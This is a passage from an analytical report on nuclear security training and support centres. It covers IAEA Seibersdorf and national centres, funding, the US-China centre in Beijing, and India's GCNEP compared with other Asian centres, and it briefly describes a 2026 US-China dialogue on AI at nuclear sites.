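The new centre also changes the role of the national centres. At the 2016 meeting in Islamabad, the IAEA said it wanted national centres to take on more of the training it was providing itself. In 2024, 34 of its 58 international training events took place at Seibersdorf. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), the centre again hosted more than half of them in 2025. The Collaborating Centres hosted 16 of the IAEA's training events in 2024, down from 24 in 2023.

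The IAEA describes Seibersdorf as a complement to national centres, and the figures partly support this. Of the 157 courses, workshops and schools the IAEA held in 2024, 37 percent were international. The rest were for one region or one country, and many took place in the states they served. But hosting a course gives local staff practice in organising and teaching, which they miss when the course moves to Seibersdorf, in Austria.

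People who cannot travel can take the IAEA's online courses instead. About 2,600 users from 141 states completed more than 5,300 modules in 2024. Only 11 percent of survey respondents said their employer or national authority had required the course, and 65 percent gave personal development as their main reason. Few employers therefore seem to have built the courses into their training programmes.

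### Who pays

All IAEA member states contribute to its regular budget, which covers part of its nuclear security work. Much of the rest comes from the Nuclear Security Fund, which holds voluntary contributions. In 2024 the fund received money from 21 states, the European Union and 16 non-governmental donors. Most of the states were rich, though Pakistan also contributed. No African state did.

The money available varies greatly from year to year. The IAEA publishes the "budget allotment", the money set aside for projects, and the percentage of the allotment it spent. The spending figures below for 2020 to 2023 are the allotment multiplied by that percentage.

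| Year | Set aside (€ million) | Spent (€ million, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 33 |

Spending was low in 2020 because the pandemic stopped most meetings and courses. It has risen every year since, although the money set aside has gone up and down. The IAEA can keep raising spending because it carries unspent money forward. It held €67 million in reserve at the end of 2024, about two years' spending at that year's rate.

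The IAEA has a list of projects it cannot afford, even though its reserve looks comfortable. Donors attach conditions to most of their gifts, so money given for one purpose cannot be spent on another. In 2024 only €3.9 million, or 9 percent of contributions, was free for the agency to use anywhere in its nuclear security programme. That was nearly twice the 2023 figure. The listed projects address needs that member states have called priorities, and the IAEA has proposed all of them to donors.

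A poor state may therefore ask for help with a real problem and wait because no donor has chosen to pay for that help. The European Union, which has given the IAEA nearly €67 million for nuclear security since 2003, told the agency's board in March 2026 that a "significant funding shortfall" remained in some parts of the programme and asked other donors to give more.

Attention to nuclear security has also faded. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes it as "in a phase of regression" since the summits ended (NTI, 2025). It attributes this partly to past success, since states have permanently removed many of the worst risks and those that remain need steady management over many years. Support centres exist for that kind of work, which is harder to present to donors as an achievement than the removal of a stock of bomb material.

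The IAEA gives states expert missions, courses, technical visits, loaned or donated equipment, and better physical protection at some sites. This assistance is not meant to keep a national centre open, and it does not cover salaries, electricity or building repairs. The state has to pay for those or find a partner government that will. Seibersdorf has a similar problem, as the IAEA was still working out in mid-2025 how to finance it in the long term.

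### Centres in practice

For the network's tenth anniversary in 2022, the managers of three centres described their work. Algeria's centre concentrates on training and scientific support. Egypt's centre provides training and technical support to every organisation in the national security system. It teaches in Arabic and English, so it can train officers who could not follow a foreign course. Brazil's centre trains people and gives priority to raising awareness. With support from the IAEA and others, it had held at least 15 events since 2013 for about 500 people in all.

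Brazil's figures amount to fewer than two events a year, which is modest for a country of its size. Its account is also the most specific of the three. All three accounts come from people with a reason to speak well of their institutions, in an article that celebrated the network.

Thailand's two centres divide the work. The Office of Atoms for Peace has written a national training strategy and a framework of the skills each job requires, and it offers courses and technical and scientific support. Chulalongkorn University teaches nuclear engineering to about 100 students and trains customs staff to use the detectors for radioactive cargo that the United States supplied to seaports under its Megaports Initiative. The arrangement resembles the "virtual" centre in the IAEA's guide, since both institutions already employed specialists and had other work to do.

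The IAEA's recent records regularly include Kenya and five of the states where the agency helped to develop centres, or where governments considered them around the time of the first summit. The table shows IAEA events in these six countries in the year to June 2025.

| Country | City | Subject of the events |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Accra | Training new regulators; transport security; introduction to nuclear forensics |
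| Kenya | Nairobi | Physical protection of radioactive material; threat assessment |
| Morocco | Rabat | Cooperation among African front-line officers |
| Tanzania | Dar es Salaam | Joining the 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention |
| Jordan | Amman | Evaluating detection systems; responding to computer security incidents |
| Kazakhstan | Almaty | Transport security for nuclear material |

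Ghana has the strongest record in this group. Its centre was already running in 2009, and 15 years later Accra hosted the six-week course for new regulators from English-speaking countries across Africa. The IAEA also sent a mission in 2024–25 to review Ghana's national plan for nuclear security. Kenya has provided a venue, and Kaboro, from Kenya, helped lead the network and worked on its workshop for planning centres.

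The computer security course in Amman was for Jordan's own staff, but Jordan's new agreement as a Collaborating Centre suggests that it will train people from other countries too. Computer security courses are among the parts of the nuclear programme closest to protecting AI systems. States' requests to the IAEA for help with computer security rose by a quarter between 2023 and 2024.

Events like these show that a country has people and rooms that the IAEA is willing to use, but they are weaker evidence that its support centre is working. For most of them the IAEA names only the city, so the host may have been a regulator, a university or a hotel. An exception is an international workshop on threat assessment in December 2024, which the IAEA says took place at Pakistan's centre of excellence in Chakri. A course also lasts only a few days or weeks, so it shows little about whether technicians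 repair the country's detectors during the rest of the year.

### Tanzania's offer to its neighbours

Heyes recorded in 2012 that Tanzania had offered to maintain its neighbours' equipment. Such an arrangement could let small states get their equipment repaired without each building a centre.

Countries can save money by sharing technicians and spare parts. If one technician can look after 40 portal monitors and five countries have eight each, a technician working for only one country would be busy a fifth of the time and would seldom see an unusual fault. One technician serving all five would have a full workload and more practice, and the countries could share one stock of spare parts. The IAEA already shares equipment in a similar way. It keeps about 1,590 detection and monitoring devices and lent 404 of them to five states in 2024, mostly for large public events, so those states did not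 have to buy devices they would rarely use.

Demand for repair skills has continued since Tanzania made its offer. States ask the IAEA for guidance on maintaining, repairing and calibrating detectors, and the agency has a research project on the subject. In the year to June 2025, it also ran four courses at Seibersdorf on using and maintaining handheld instruments.

Sharing a technician also has drawbacks. If the only technician leaves, five countries lose their repair service at once, so a regional service needs at least two. A visiting technician must either bring a radioactive check source across a border or borrow one from the host, and both require permission. The host must also let a foreigner learn which of its detectors are broken, which a smuggler would want to know. The governments must agree on who pays for travel and parts, and on whose monitor to repair first when several fail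 together. Heyes recorded an offer of repairs, not repairs carried out, so Tanzania's example supports the idea of shared maintenance but doesn't prove that neighbours will use it.

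## What did China and the United States build in Beijing, and what became of it?

In January 2011, the Chinese and American governments agreed to build China's centre in Fangshan, a district on the south-western edge of Beijing. It opened in March 2016 and is one of the largest centres of its kind. Unlike the centres in Ghana and Tanzania, it was a joint project of two nuclear-armed rivals. Their official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, but China still runs the centre.

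### Cooperation before 2011

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a first-hand account of those years. Hecker directed Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, until 1997 and helped to start the programme, so he is also an advocate for it. In June 1998 the two sides held a week-long demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research institute in Beijing. They showed Chinese officials how physical protection, material control and accounting could work as one system. China's nuclear weapons laboratory took part in this early work.

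The programme collapsed the next year. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified information, but thought Chinese designers had probably used it to inform their own work rather than to copy American warheads. The panel also saw possible value in scientific contacts and advised against abandoning them. According to Hecker, Washington ignored this advice, and China cut off all contact with the US Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

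In 2004, China's weapons scientists considered resuming cooperation with the United States, but the general in charge of the weapons programme first wanted a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", so the department never sent it. The weapons scientists mostly stayed out, and the American laboratories worked with China's civilian agencies instead.

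That civilian work prepared the way for the centre. *Technical Cooperation in U.S.* (Pregenzer, 2011), by a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, lists some of it. In 2005 experts from both countries evaluated the physical protection of two buildings at the China Institute of Atomic Energy and set up an outdoor sensor test field there. Before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at sites holding radioactive sources near the venues.

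### From the agreement to the opening

The US energy secretary, Steven Chu, and the chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority, Chen Qiufa, signed the agreement in Washington during a state visit by President Hu Jintao. World Nuclear News' *USA and China cooperate on nuclear security* describes the planned central site, where nuclear workers would learn to measure and account for material, design security systems and practise armed response. A second agreement provided for a centre at the port of Qinhuangdao, where Chinese customs officers would learn to use radiation detectors supplied by the United States.

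In November 2011, China set up the State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC), under the China Atomic Energy Authority, to build and run the Beijing site. The government intended to make the site "a regional center for technology exchange, education and training" (Beijing Review, 2012).

The project ran late. Pregenzer had expected construction to start in 2012 at the earliest, but it began in 2013. Builders finished the centre in December 2015, and the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, attended the opening on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last Nuclear Security Summit. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016) reports more than 50 earlier training events and technical exchanges between the two sides. Materials from these events and exchanges became the basis for the centre's Chinese courses.

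### Who paid for what

China provided the site, put up the buildings, hired the staff and pays the running costs. The United States contributed equipment and knowledge. *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016), a joint account by American and Chinese officials and scientists, lists instruments for measuring nuclear material, certified reference materials, help with writing courses, and teaching in the first phase of operation. Certified reference materials are samples of very precisely known composition, which a laboratory needs to check that its instruments read correctly.

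Several American laboratories shared the work. Sandia's test facilities were the main model for those in Beijing, and its experts were already working with Chinese designers in 2011. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State advised on the physical protection courses and taught the Chinese instructors, according to Constantin and colleagues. Training the instructors mattered more later than the equipment did, because China could then hold the courses without American teachers.

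Neither government's announcement gave the cost of its share. Pregenzer called the centre "a substantial investment by both countries" but gave no figure, and the Department of Energy's statement on the opening doesn't include one. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a summary of an October 2014 meeting of experts, reports that specialists in both countries thought by then that China could afford its own security upgrades. This helps explain how the costs were divided, since supplying instruments and advice for a Chinese-owned site was easier for the United States to defend than paying for upgrades.

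### What trainees do there

The centre has about 28,000 square metres of buildings, including a dormitory for students and visiting lecturers. Its staff teach 26 courses. Most of the practical work takes place in six facilities.

In the analytical laboratory, trainees learn to measure how much uranium or plutonium an item contains. For destructive tests, they take a small sample, prepare it and put it through a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight to show which isotopes are present. These tests are very accurate, but cutting open every fuel assembly is impractical, so trainees also learn to measure whole assemblies and sealed waste drums from the outside, using the radiation or heat they give off.

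The accounting facility is a mock-up of a workshop that handles nuclear material in bulk, as powder or liquid. Bulk material is harder to track than fuel rods because some of it always sticks to pipes and containers. A thief could try to take a little at a time and hide the loss within the normal measurement error. Trainees account for the mock material and its residues and work out whether any is missing.

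The outdoor physical protection field has an entry gate, cameras and several types of fence and ground sensor, including microwave, infrared and buried cable. Gaspar reports in *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*, an article in the IAEA's magazine, that trainees climb the fences themselves. Playing the intruder can teach them what sets off a sensor. The field also has equipment for training the people who protect nuclear material transported by train.

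A mock bunker for storing nuclear material stands nearby. Instructors use it to show how the layers of a defence work together. A thermal camera and vibration sensor detect an intruder, and barriers and coils of wire slow him down until the guards arrive. Without the barriers, the guards may arrive too late even if a sensor detects him.

The guards train in the response force facility. *SNSTC's Practice in Training and Human Capacity Building*, by Chen and Liu, two members of the centre's staff, describes a range where up to eight people at a time fire live ammunition or laser guns at projected images up to 50 metres away. Machines simulate wind, rain, snow, thunder and lightning. In a second area, without live fire, groups of guards clear rooms laid out like those of a nuclear facility. They follow a set route against the clock and face both human opponents and mechanical targets.

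The environmental laboratory mainly tests equipment. Technicians shake a sensor on a vibrating table, spray it with salt mist, blast it with sand and expose it to heat, damp and strong light. A detector that works in a Beijing classroom may fail within months on a humid coast, so the tests help any country choosing what to buy. The tests were also a main subject of the September 2019 agreement that made the China Atomic Energy Authority an IAEA Collaborating Centre.

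This is far more than most states need. Gaspar notes that countries with small nuclear programmes may have no use for facilities this large. China had 47 power reactors in commercial operation by September 2019 and was building more, so it had a better case for a large site than almost any other country.

### How many people it has trained

Constantin and colleagues give the centre's capacity as 2,000 trainees a year. Three somewhat different counts of its actual output date from around the end of 2019.

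| Source | Total trained | From outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Liu | more than 3,500 | 30 percent (about 1,050) |
| Gaspar | more than 3,000 | 800 |
| IAEA report on the network's 2019 meeting | 3,000 | 700 |

The last row comes from remarks that a deputy director of the centre made to the IAEA. All three counts probably rest on the centre's own records. Chen and Liu include workshops as well as courses, which may explain their higher total. They also give the same figures for two periods, one starting in 2016 and the other with the SNSTC's creation in 2011, so some events may have taken place before the site opened.

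On any of these counts, the centre operated well below capacity. Between its opening and September 2019, it could have trained about 7,000 people but trained 3,000 to 3,500, or at most half. That is not a bad result for a new institution. The number of individuals is probably smaller, because someone who attended two courses may count twice.

The counts agree more closely on Chinese participants, with roughly 2,200 to 2,450 from nuclear plants, other facilities and law enforcement. The 700 to 1,050 foreign participants over three and a half years amount to 200 to 300 a year. That is respectable, but about half the rate at which the IAEA's centre at Seibersdorf later trained people. Gaspar does not name the foreign participants' countries. Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) who wrote about the centre in 2026, says only that the trainees come from across the Asia-Pacific.

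Attendance figures do not measure whether trainees guarded reactors better afterwards. Chen and Liu mention that the SNSTC has drafted national rules on the skills required for each nuclear security job. If employers had to apply these rules, they would have a standard for judging people who return from Beijing, which could help to show whether the training improved their work.

### Training together without sharing secrets

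Joint work on security risks revealing weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, such as gaps in a fence's sensor coverage or how long guards take to arrive. Chinese officials worried about American experts visiting sensitive sites. After the Cox committee, many Americans suspected that any laboratory contact would help Chinese spies.

The centre reduced the risk by letting both sides meet in a place that held few real secrets. An American instructor could use the mock bunker to explain how to protect a plutonium store without seeing a real Chinese one, and a Chinese guard could practise defending a building without describing the one where he worked. The experts who met in 2014 thought the two countries could share good security practice without disclosing sensitive information. By then, American specialists had made only a few visits to Chinese sites with weapons-usable material. Most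 of the experts expected such visits to remain rare and much of the cooperation to take place at the new centre. Some wanted more site visits, perhaps starting with the least sensitive places.

The choice of partners and subjects was a further safeguard. The SNSTC belongs to China's civilian nuclear authority, and the subjects were guarding, measuring and accounting for nuclear material, which have little to do with warhead design.

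But security methods can spread even when no secrets are shared. Pregenzer pointed out in 2011 that the centre's facilities would be "broadly applicable to military applications", and she saw this as an opportunity for the two countries to discuss the security of weapons. Hecker believes that China's defence sites did benefit, by learning from the civilian institutes. He welcomes this because good security makes warheads and plutonium harder to steal, whoever owns them. However, the Washington Times (2025) reported that a House committee investigation had found that China used collaboration with the Department of Energy to advance its nuclear weapons and other high-technology arms. That charge concerns the department's work with China in general, and helping to guard nuclear material is different from helping to design weapons.

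Relying on replicas meant that the Americans could not see the results. In Russia they had often insisted on visiting the sites where they paid for improvements, to confirm that the work was done and to look for further weaknesses. In China they could inspect the equipment at the centre but had little way to find out whether a guard force elsewhere had changed its habits. In his article, Hecker concludes that cooperation "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but it is safer to rely on his statement that nobody is sure how much of the work in the early 2000s the defence complex adopted.

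### How official cooperation ended

The Department of Energy said at the opening that it looked forward to "continued engagement", and Yaegle and colleagues expected the two sides to keep developing courses together. Within about four years most of this cooperation had lapsed, though no single law or decision ended it.

Einhorn (2020), in *US Nonproliferation Cooperation with Russia and China*, gives the clearest account of the decline. Einhorn, who approved the first laboratory exchanges with China as a State Department official in 1994, writes that nuclear security cooperation fell significantly between 2016 and 2020 as US-Chinese relations worsened. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese military bodies and personnel for buying Russian arms. In 2019 it penalised the China General Nuclear Power Group, a large state-owned reactor company, for diverting American nuclear technology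 to military and other unauthorised uses. Both measures angered Beijing, though neither concerned guard training.

The senior meetings that had steered the cooperation stopped, but some working-level technical contacts were still going on in 2020. Einhorn does not say when American instructors last taught at the centre, and the joint teaching may have faded out without anyone deciding to end it. The plan had been for the United States to help with teaching only in the initial phase, so some of the decline would have come even if relations had been good.

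In its defence act for fiscal year 2017, Congress prohibited spending on nuclear projects in Russia. For 2018 it again barred nuclear security contracts with Russia and nuclear security assistance to it, unless the energy secretary certified that an urgent nuclear threat had arisen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Major FMWG-Related Provisions* (2017), which reviews the nuclear security provisions of the 2018 act, lists no such prohibition for China.

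In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress barred citizens and "agents" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, starting on 15 April 2025 (Ambrose, 2024). The energy secretary can make exceptions case by case, and the rule does not apply to people who are also American citizens or permanent residents. The following year's act also requires the department to train specialists to protect employees from foreign spies during laboratory exchanges abroad, according to The Washington Times.

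These rules came too late to explain the breakdown, but they make it harder to reverse. A Chinese engineer who wanted to compare the Beijing test field with the original at Sandia would now probably need a waiver from a US cabinet member. The restriction does not by itself stop an American from teaching in Beijing. Pacific Northwest, which trained the Chinese instructors, is not one of the three laboratories that Ambrose names.

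### The dialogue of July 2026

Experts have continued some of the contact that officials ended. Since 2018 NTI and two Chinese bodies, the SNSTC and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, have organised a Track II dialogue, in which specialists from both countries meet without formally representing their governments. The most recent meeting took place at the Beijing centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, ten years after the centre opened.

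"Track II" describes the American side better than the Chinese one. NTI is private, while the SNSTC belongs to a government authority, and its deputy director, Wang Yuqing, gave one of the opening speeches. The Chinese government can therefore learn directly what the Americans said, but NTI has to persuade officials in Washington to listen.

AI was one of the three themes. According to Thorpe, participants thought that AI models could help a site test its defences against more realistic attacks, keep track of nuclear material, particularly in transit, and manage its data. NTI also lists intrusion detection among the uses they discussed. Thorpe reports that participants also worried that attackers could use AI in cyberattacks to damage critical systems, that staff could come to rely on a model and stop exercising their own judgement, and that the model could make a mistake.

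The participants agreed that humans must stay involved at every stage when a nuclear facility uses AI to make decisions. They also agreed that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern the use of AI in nuclear security, and that countries new to nuclear technology should make training in AI safety a priority.

These principles are sensible but very general. "Human in the loop" could mean an operator who checks each alarm on camera before sending guards, or one who confirms several hundred alarms a shift without checking them. Thorpe's article doesn't say which the participants meant, who would pay the IAEA or what the training would teach. The discussion was also about AI as a tool and a threat at nuclear sites, which is a different problem from protecting AI models from theft.

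The meeting also covered other matters on which the two countries' interests are close. Both delegations held that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities. They discussed a 2027 conference that will review the amended physical protection convention, and rules for small modular reactors, whose security needs could cancel out much of the savings from building them in factories.

Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of similar US–China dialogues on nuclear weapons policy, some of which officials attended in a private capacity. Roberts found that the dialogues had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrines and terms, but had neither led to lasting policy changes nor greatly reduced mistrust.

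### Success or failure?

The available evidence suggests that the Beijing site has done well as a training centre. China has kept it open for ten years, most of them with little or no official American help. It has trained people from China and abroad, and it hosted the annual meeting of the IAEA's network in 2019. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, visited later, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Hecker calls it one of the most modern and sophisticated centres of its kind.

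The attendance figures call for some caution because none extends beyond 2019, and a site can stay open and host visitors while its classrooms are half empty. Surviving the loss of a foreign partner is also a weaker achievement for China than it would be for Ghana, because China paid the centre's bills from the beginning. When the Americans withdrew, the centre kept its budget but lost advice, teaching and a source of new equipment.

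The centre was much less successful as a channel between governments, though the Department of Energy named exchanges between the two countries as one of the centre's three main functions. Pregenzer had hoped for more, including joint tests of ways to monitor future cuts in nuclear arms. The official exchanges shrank within a few years, and by 2026 both Thorpe and NTI described official engagement as broken off. The weapons laboratories never regained the direct ties they had lost in 1999.

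Disputes over Russian arms and diverted technology ended the cooperation, and no training centre could have settled them. Still, the division of work between the two sides made it easy for the United States to leave. It owned nothing in Fangshan and had no continuing role in running the courses, so once the senior meetings stopped, little obliged anyone in Washington to keep in touch. Joint management might have kept the Americans involved longer, but China would then have depended on a partner whose policy changed, and the centre might have closed.

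The Beijing centre still has a diplomatic use as one of the few technical sites where Chinese and American experts can meet. Hecker recalls that after 2013 China severely restricted foreign travel by his contacts in its weapons programme, so most of his seminars with them had to take place in China. American laboratories are now largely closed to Chinese citizens as well. Thorpe thinks the two governments would find it extremely difficult to build such a place together today.

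## What has India's centre done, and how do its Asian counterparts differ?

India announced its Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership (GCNEP) at the 2010 summit, where China also promised to cooperate on a centre. The United States became a partner in both. GCNEP has a much wider remit than the Beijing centre. Only one of its five schools is for nuclear security, and the others cover advanced reactors, radiation safety, the analysis of nuclear materials, and the uses of radiation in fields such as medicine and farming. Even so, more than half of the events GCNEP has listed since its campus opened in 2017 concern security. The total number of events has fallen sharply over the same period.

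### From pledge to campus

India and the United States signed an agreement on the centre in November 2010. GCNEP had no campus yet, so it began work elsewhere. It lists 14 events for 2015, eight of which were talks for pupils and students in Haryana, the state next to Delhi where the campus was to be built. The rest included a two-week course in Mumbai on designing security systems for nuclear sites, and two exchanges with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, held in the United States and the Netherlands. GCNEP lists 13 events for 2016, most of them in Mumbai and Hyderabad.

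At this stage GCNEP resembled the "virtual" centre in the IAEA's guide. Most of its course directors worked for the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), India's main nuclear laboratory.

The government built the campus in two phases. According to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of Work on GCNEP* (2018), an answer to a question in parliament, Phase I cost 1.42 billion rupees and ended in March 2017. The campus opened in April 2017. The government approved 8.11 billion rupees for Phase II and expected to finish it in September 2020.

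It missed that date by years. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of work of the Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2023), an answer from February, reports that work on Phase II had started and gives a new deadline of September 2023. The department's *Global Centre of Nuclear Energy Partnership (GCNEP) in Haryana* (2023), from August, gives a deadline of September 2025. The February answer also puts the "total investment made" at 9.53 billion rupees, about $115 million at the time. That is the sum of the Phase I cost and the amount approved for Phase II, so it is probably the budget rather than what the government had spent.

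All three answers went to Deepender Singh Hooda, a member of parliament from Haryana who repeatedly asked when the centre would be finished. He also asked which other countries belonged to it, as he understood it to be a multinational research facility. The department replied that GCNEP was not multinational and that the Indian government had set it up. The word "global" in its name refers to its agreements with foreign partners. It had 17 of these by August 2025, including one with the IAEA.

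In March 2025 Grossi, the IAEA's head, inaugurated a new building with laboratories for the schools. He also introduced a six-month course in nuclear engineering. The Department of Atomic Energy's *DG IAEA Inaugurates S N Bose Building* (2025) does not state whether the building is part of Phase II.

### What the lists of events show

GCNEP publishes a yearly list of its events and usually names the school responsible for each. The table below counts the entries in *Programs in 2017*, *Programs in 2018* and five later lists. It leaves out 2020 and 2021, the main pandemic years. The fourth column adds events outside the security school on closely related subjects, such as accounting for nuclear material or responding to a dirty bomb.

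| Year | All events | Security school | Security and related subjects | With the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2018 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 2019 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 2022 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 24 | 32 | 16 |

On this count, 56 percent of the events concerned security. Eight of the other 25 were diplomatic, such as meetings of joint committees with the United States and Vietnam. Another eight dealt with reactors, nuclear fuel and related science. The remaining nine dealt mostly with radiation safety and the uses of radiation.

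Heyes classed GCNEP in 2012 as mainly a reactor research body. Its events since then do not fit that description, although a count of events is weak evidence about the research done between them. In August 2025 a member of parliament asked what research projects were under way. The reply, the Department of Atomic Energy's *Role of Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2025), describes training programmes and partnerships but names no research project.

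The campus did not lead to more events. GCNEP listed 13 events in 2016, before it had a campus, and 13 in 2018, its busiest year since then. The campus did bring foreign trainees at first. Shortly before it opened, India agreed that the IAEA could use the facilities to train experts from the region and beyond, and in 2018 the agency took part in seven events.

GCNEP listed 35 events in its first three years on the campus but only 22 in the four years from 2022, including two in 2023. The IAEA's new centre at Seibersdorf may have taken some of the international courses, but it opened in October 2023, too late to explain most of that year's drop.

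The most worrying gap is in the training of India's own staff. GCNEP's five-day national course on physical protection ran every year from 2015 to 2019. GCNEP lists an eighth course in July 2022 but no ninth in the next three years. It no longer appears to teach the subject regularly, though BARC or the nuclear sites may do so themselves.

The security school has moved towards meetings of specialists. Only one of its five events in 2024 and 2025 was a training course, held by the IAEA, on protecting radioactive material in transport. The others were exchanges with British or American experts. For example, GCNEP lists a week-long exchange with American experts in July 2024 on software that simulates a central alarm station. Such exchanges can improve instructors' knowledge, but they do not directly train guards.

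### Trainees and staff

The department told parliament in August 2025 that GCNEP had held more than 100 programmes, including national ones. It did not give the number of trainees, their countries, the staff size or the annual running costs. If the programmes averaged 25 people, a generous guess, GCNEP would have trained about 2,500. The Beijing centre trained at least 3,000 in its first three and a half years.

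Of the 13 events listed for 2018, people from BARC directed nine, and a single GCNEP official was a contact for 12. GCNEP therefore seems to be a small organisation that hosts courses taught largely by others. This keeps costs down and gives trainees access to working scientists, but it also makes the courses depend on how much time BARC can spare.

Bangladesh, a newcomer to nuclear power, is the only country for which GCNEP lists a series of security courses. In December 2016, officials from its atomic energy commission spent three days in Hyderabad learning to protect nuclear power plants. Members of its armed forces took a five-day course in July 2018. A year later, the armed forces sent people to the campus for two weeks to study physical protection and the response to radiation emergencies. GCNEP's *Training Schedule* lists the fundamentals of radiation as the first lecture of the two-week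 course, so it was open to beginners. The series is close to the help a poorer state needs from a neighbour, but the later lists include no further course for Bangladesh.

### Is the mandate too broad?

The government presents the breadth of GCNEP as its main strength. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2025) describes the centre as unique for its "holistic vision of nuclear energy". This breadth can be useful in practice because safety and security sometimes conflict. For example, a locked door that stops a thief can also delay workers escaping a fire. GCNEP held a course on this overlap in August 2017. Constantin and colleagues consider the disconnect between safety and security one of the biggest challenges for the nuclear industry worldwide. The centre's schools can also help each other, since a laboratory that analyses nuclear materials can identify a sample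 police have seized. A country planning its first reactor can also send its engineers, regulators and guards to the same place.

The argument against making security one of several subjects at a centre is that it may lose out to subjects with more prestige, as Heyes feared. GCNEP's event lists do not show this so far. Security and related subjects made up 57 percent of events in 2017–2019 and 55 percent in 2022–2025, so they roughly kept their share while the whole programme shrank.

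The six-month engineering course could change the balance. It covers reactor physics, the fuel cycle, radiation safety, new uses of nuclear technology, and safeguards, which are the checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The department's description does not mention guarding sites or material. Each batch is to have 40 foreign and 10 Indian trainees. One batch would therefore take as much trainee time as 52 one-week courses for 25 people each, which is nearly the total number of events in the table. GCNEP's list for 2025 does not include the course.

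GCNEP also serves a diplomatic purpose, which probably helps to keep it operating. The agreement with the United States has outlasted American cooperation with the Beijing centre. In October 2020 the two countries' foreign and defence ministers agreed to extend it by ten years. World Nuclear News' *India, USA extend nuclear cooperation partnership* reports that both sides promised to jointly develop training for other countries, including online courses.

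At the same meeting, the United States repeated its support for India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that restricts trade in nuclear technology. The ministers also welcomed progress on a plan to build six American reactors in India. Every member of the group has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India has not, so it has to persuade them in other ways that it is a responsible nuclear power. Training foreigners in nuclear security helps it do so. But a government can count agreements as success even when little training takes place. GCNEP's partners rose from 16 to 17 between March and August 2025, in a year when it listed five events.

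### How the parent body shapes a centre

Constantin and colleagues attribute the differences between the East Asian centres to national priorities and to the organisations that run them. The contrast is clearest between Japan and South Korea, which both train many foreigners.

Japan's Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security (ISCN) belongs to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which is mainly a research organisation. The education and science ministry funds ISCN, which is in Tokai and has offered courses since 2011. Its staff also do research, such as on measuring the plutonium in spent fuel and the melted fuel at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its remit is therefore wide, like GCNEP's, but most of its work concerns security or preventing weapons proliferation.

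ISCN aims its training largely at states new to nuclear power. By 2017 it had worked with Vietnam, Malaysia, Bangladesh, Kazakhstan, Turkey and several others. Trainees practise in a virtual reality system and in an outdoor field with real fences and sensors. ISCN also runs workshops for Japanese plant operators with the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), an organisation that promotes good practice in the industry. In some workshops, professional actors perform a security incident and the participants then discuss it. Participants said this gave them a more realistic sense of the threat than lectures did.

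South Korea's International Nuclear Nonproliferation and Security Academy (INSA) is part of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), in Daejeon. The national nuclear regulator probably oversees KINAC, as Salisbury and Hobbs (2015) state in *Centers of Excellence in East Asia*. Constantin and colleagues instead name the Ministry of Education, Science and Technology, but South Korea broke up that ministry in 2013.

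INSA's courses reflect the work of its parent organisation. It offers foreigners five-day courses in security, safeguards and export controls at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. It also trains domestic plant operators and their inspectors, and has a site where staff cut through fences and test crash barriers. INSA has agreements with several universities, which is close to what Heyes recommended.

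A regulator that runs a training centre can require training and check the results when it inspects sites, but operators may be reluctant to discuss their weaknesses in front of a body that can punish them. A centre run by a reactor operator has the opposite strengths. Indonesia has a centre of each kind. The nuclear operator's centre tested the IAEA's draft method for assessing security culture at the operator's research reactors, and the IAEA used the results to improve its guidance.

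| Centre | Parent body | Main audience | Output on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: GCNEP | Department of Atomic Energy | Indian nuclear staff; partner countries | More than 100 programmes by August 2025 |
| Japan: ISCN | Research organisation | Japanese staff; Asian states new to nuclear power | More than 1,500 people by 2014 |
| South Korea: INSA | Nonproliferation institute under the regulator | Inspectors and plant staff, Korean and foreign | Planned to train 1,000 people a year |
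| Malaysia: support centre | Regulator | Police, customs and maritime officers | 80 officers and ten trainers in 2012 |
| Indonesia: security culture centre | Reactor operator | Its own staff; some regional events | Trial of the IAEA's assessment method |
| Indonesia: security and emergency centre | Regulator | Regulator, operator, police and customs | First course in 2014 |

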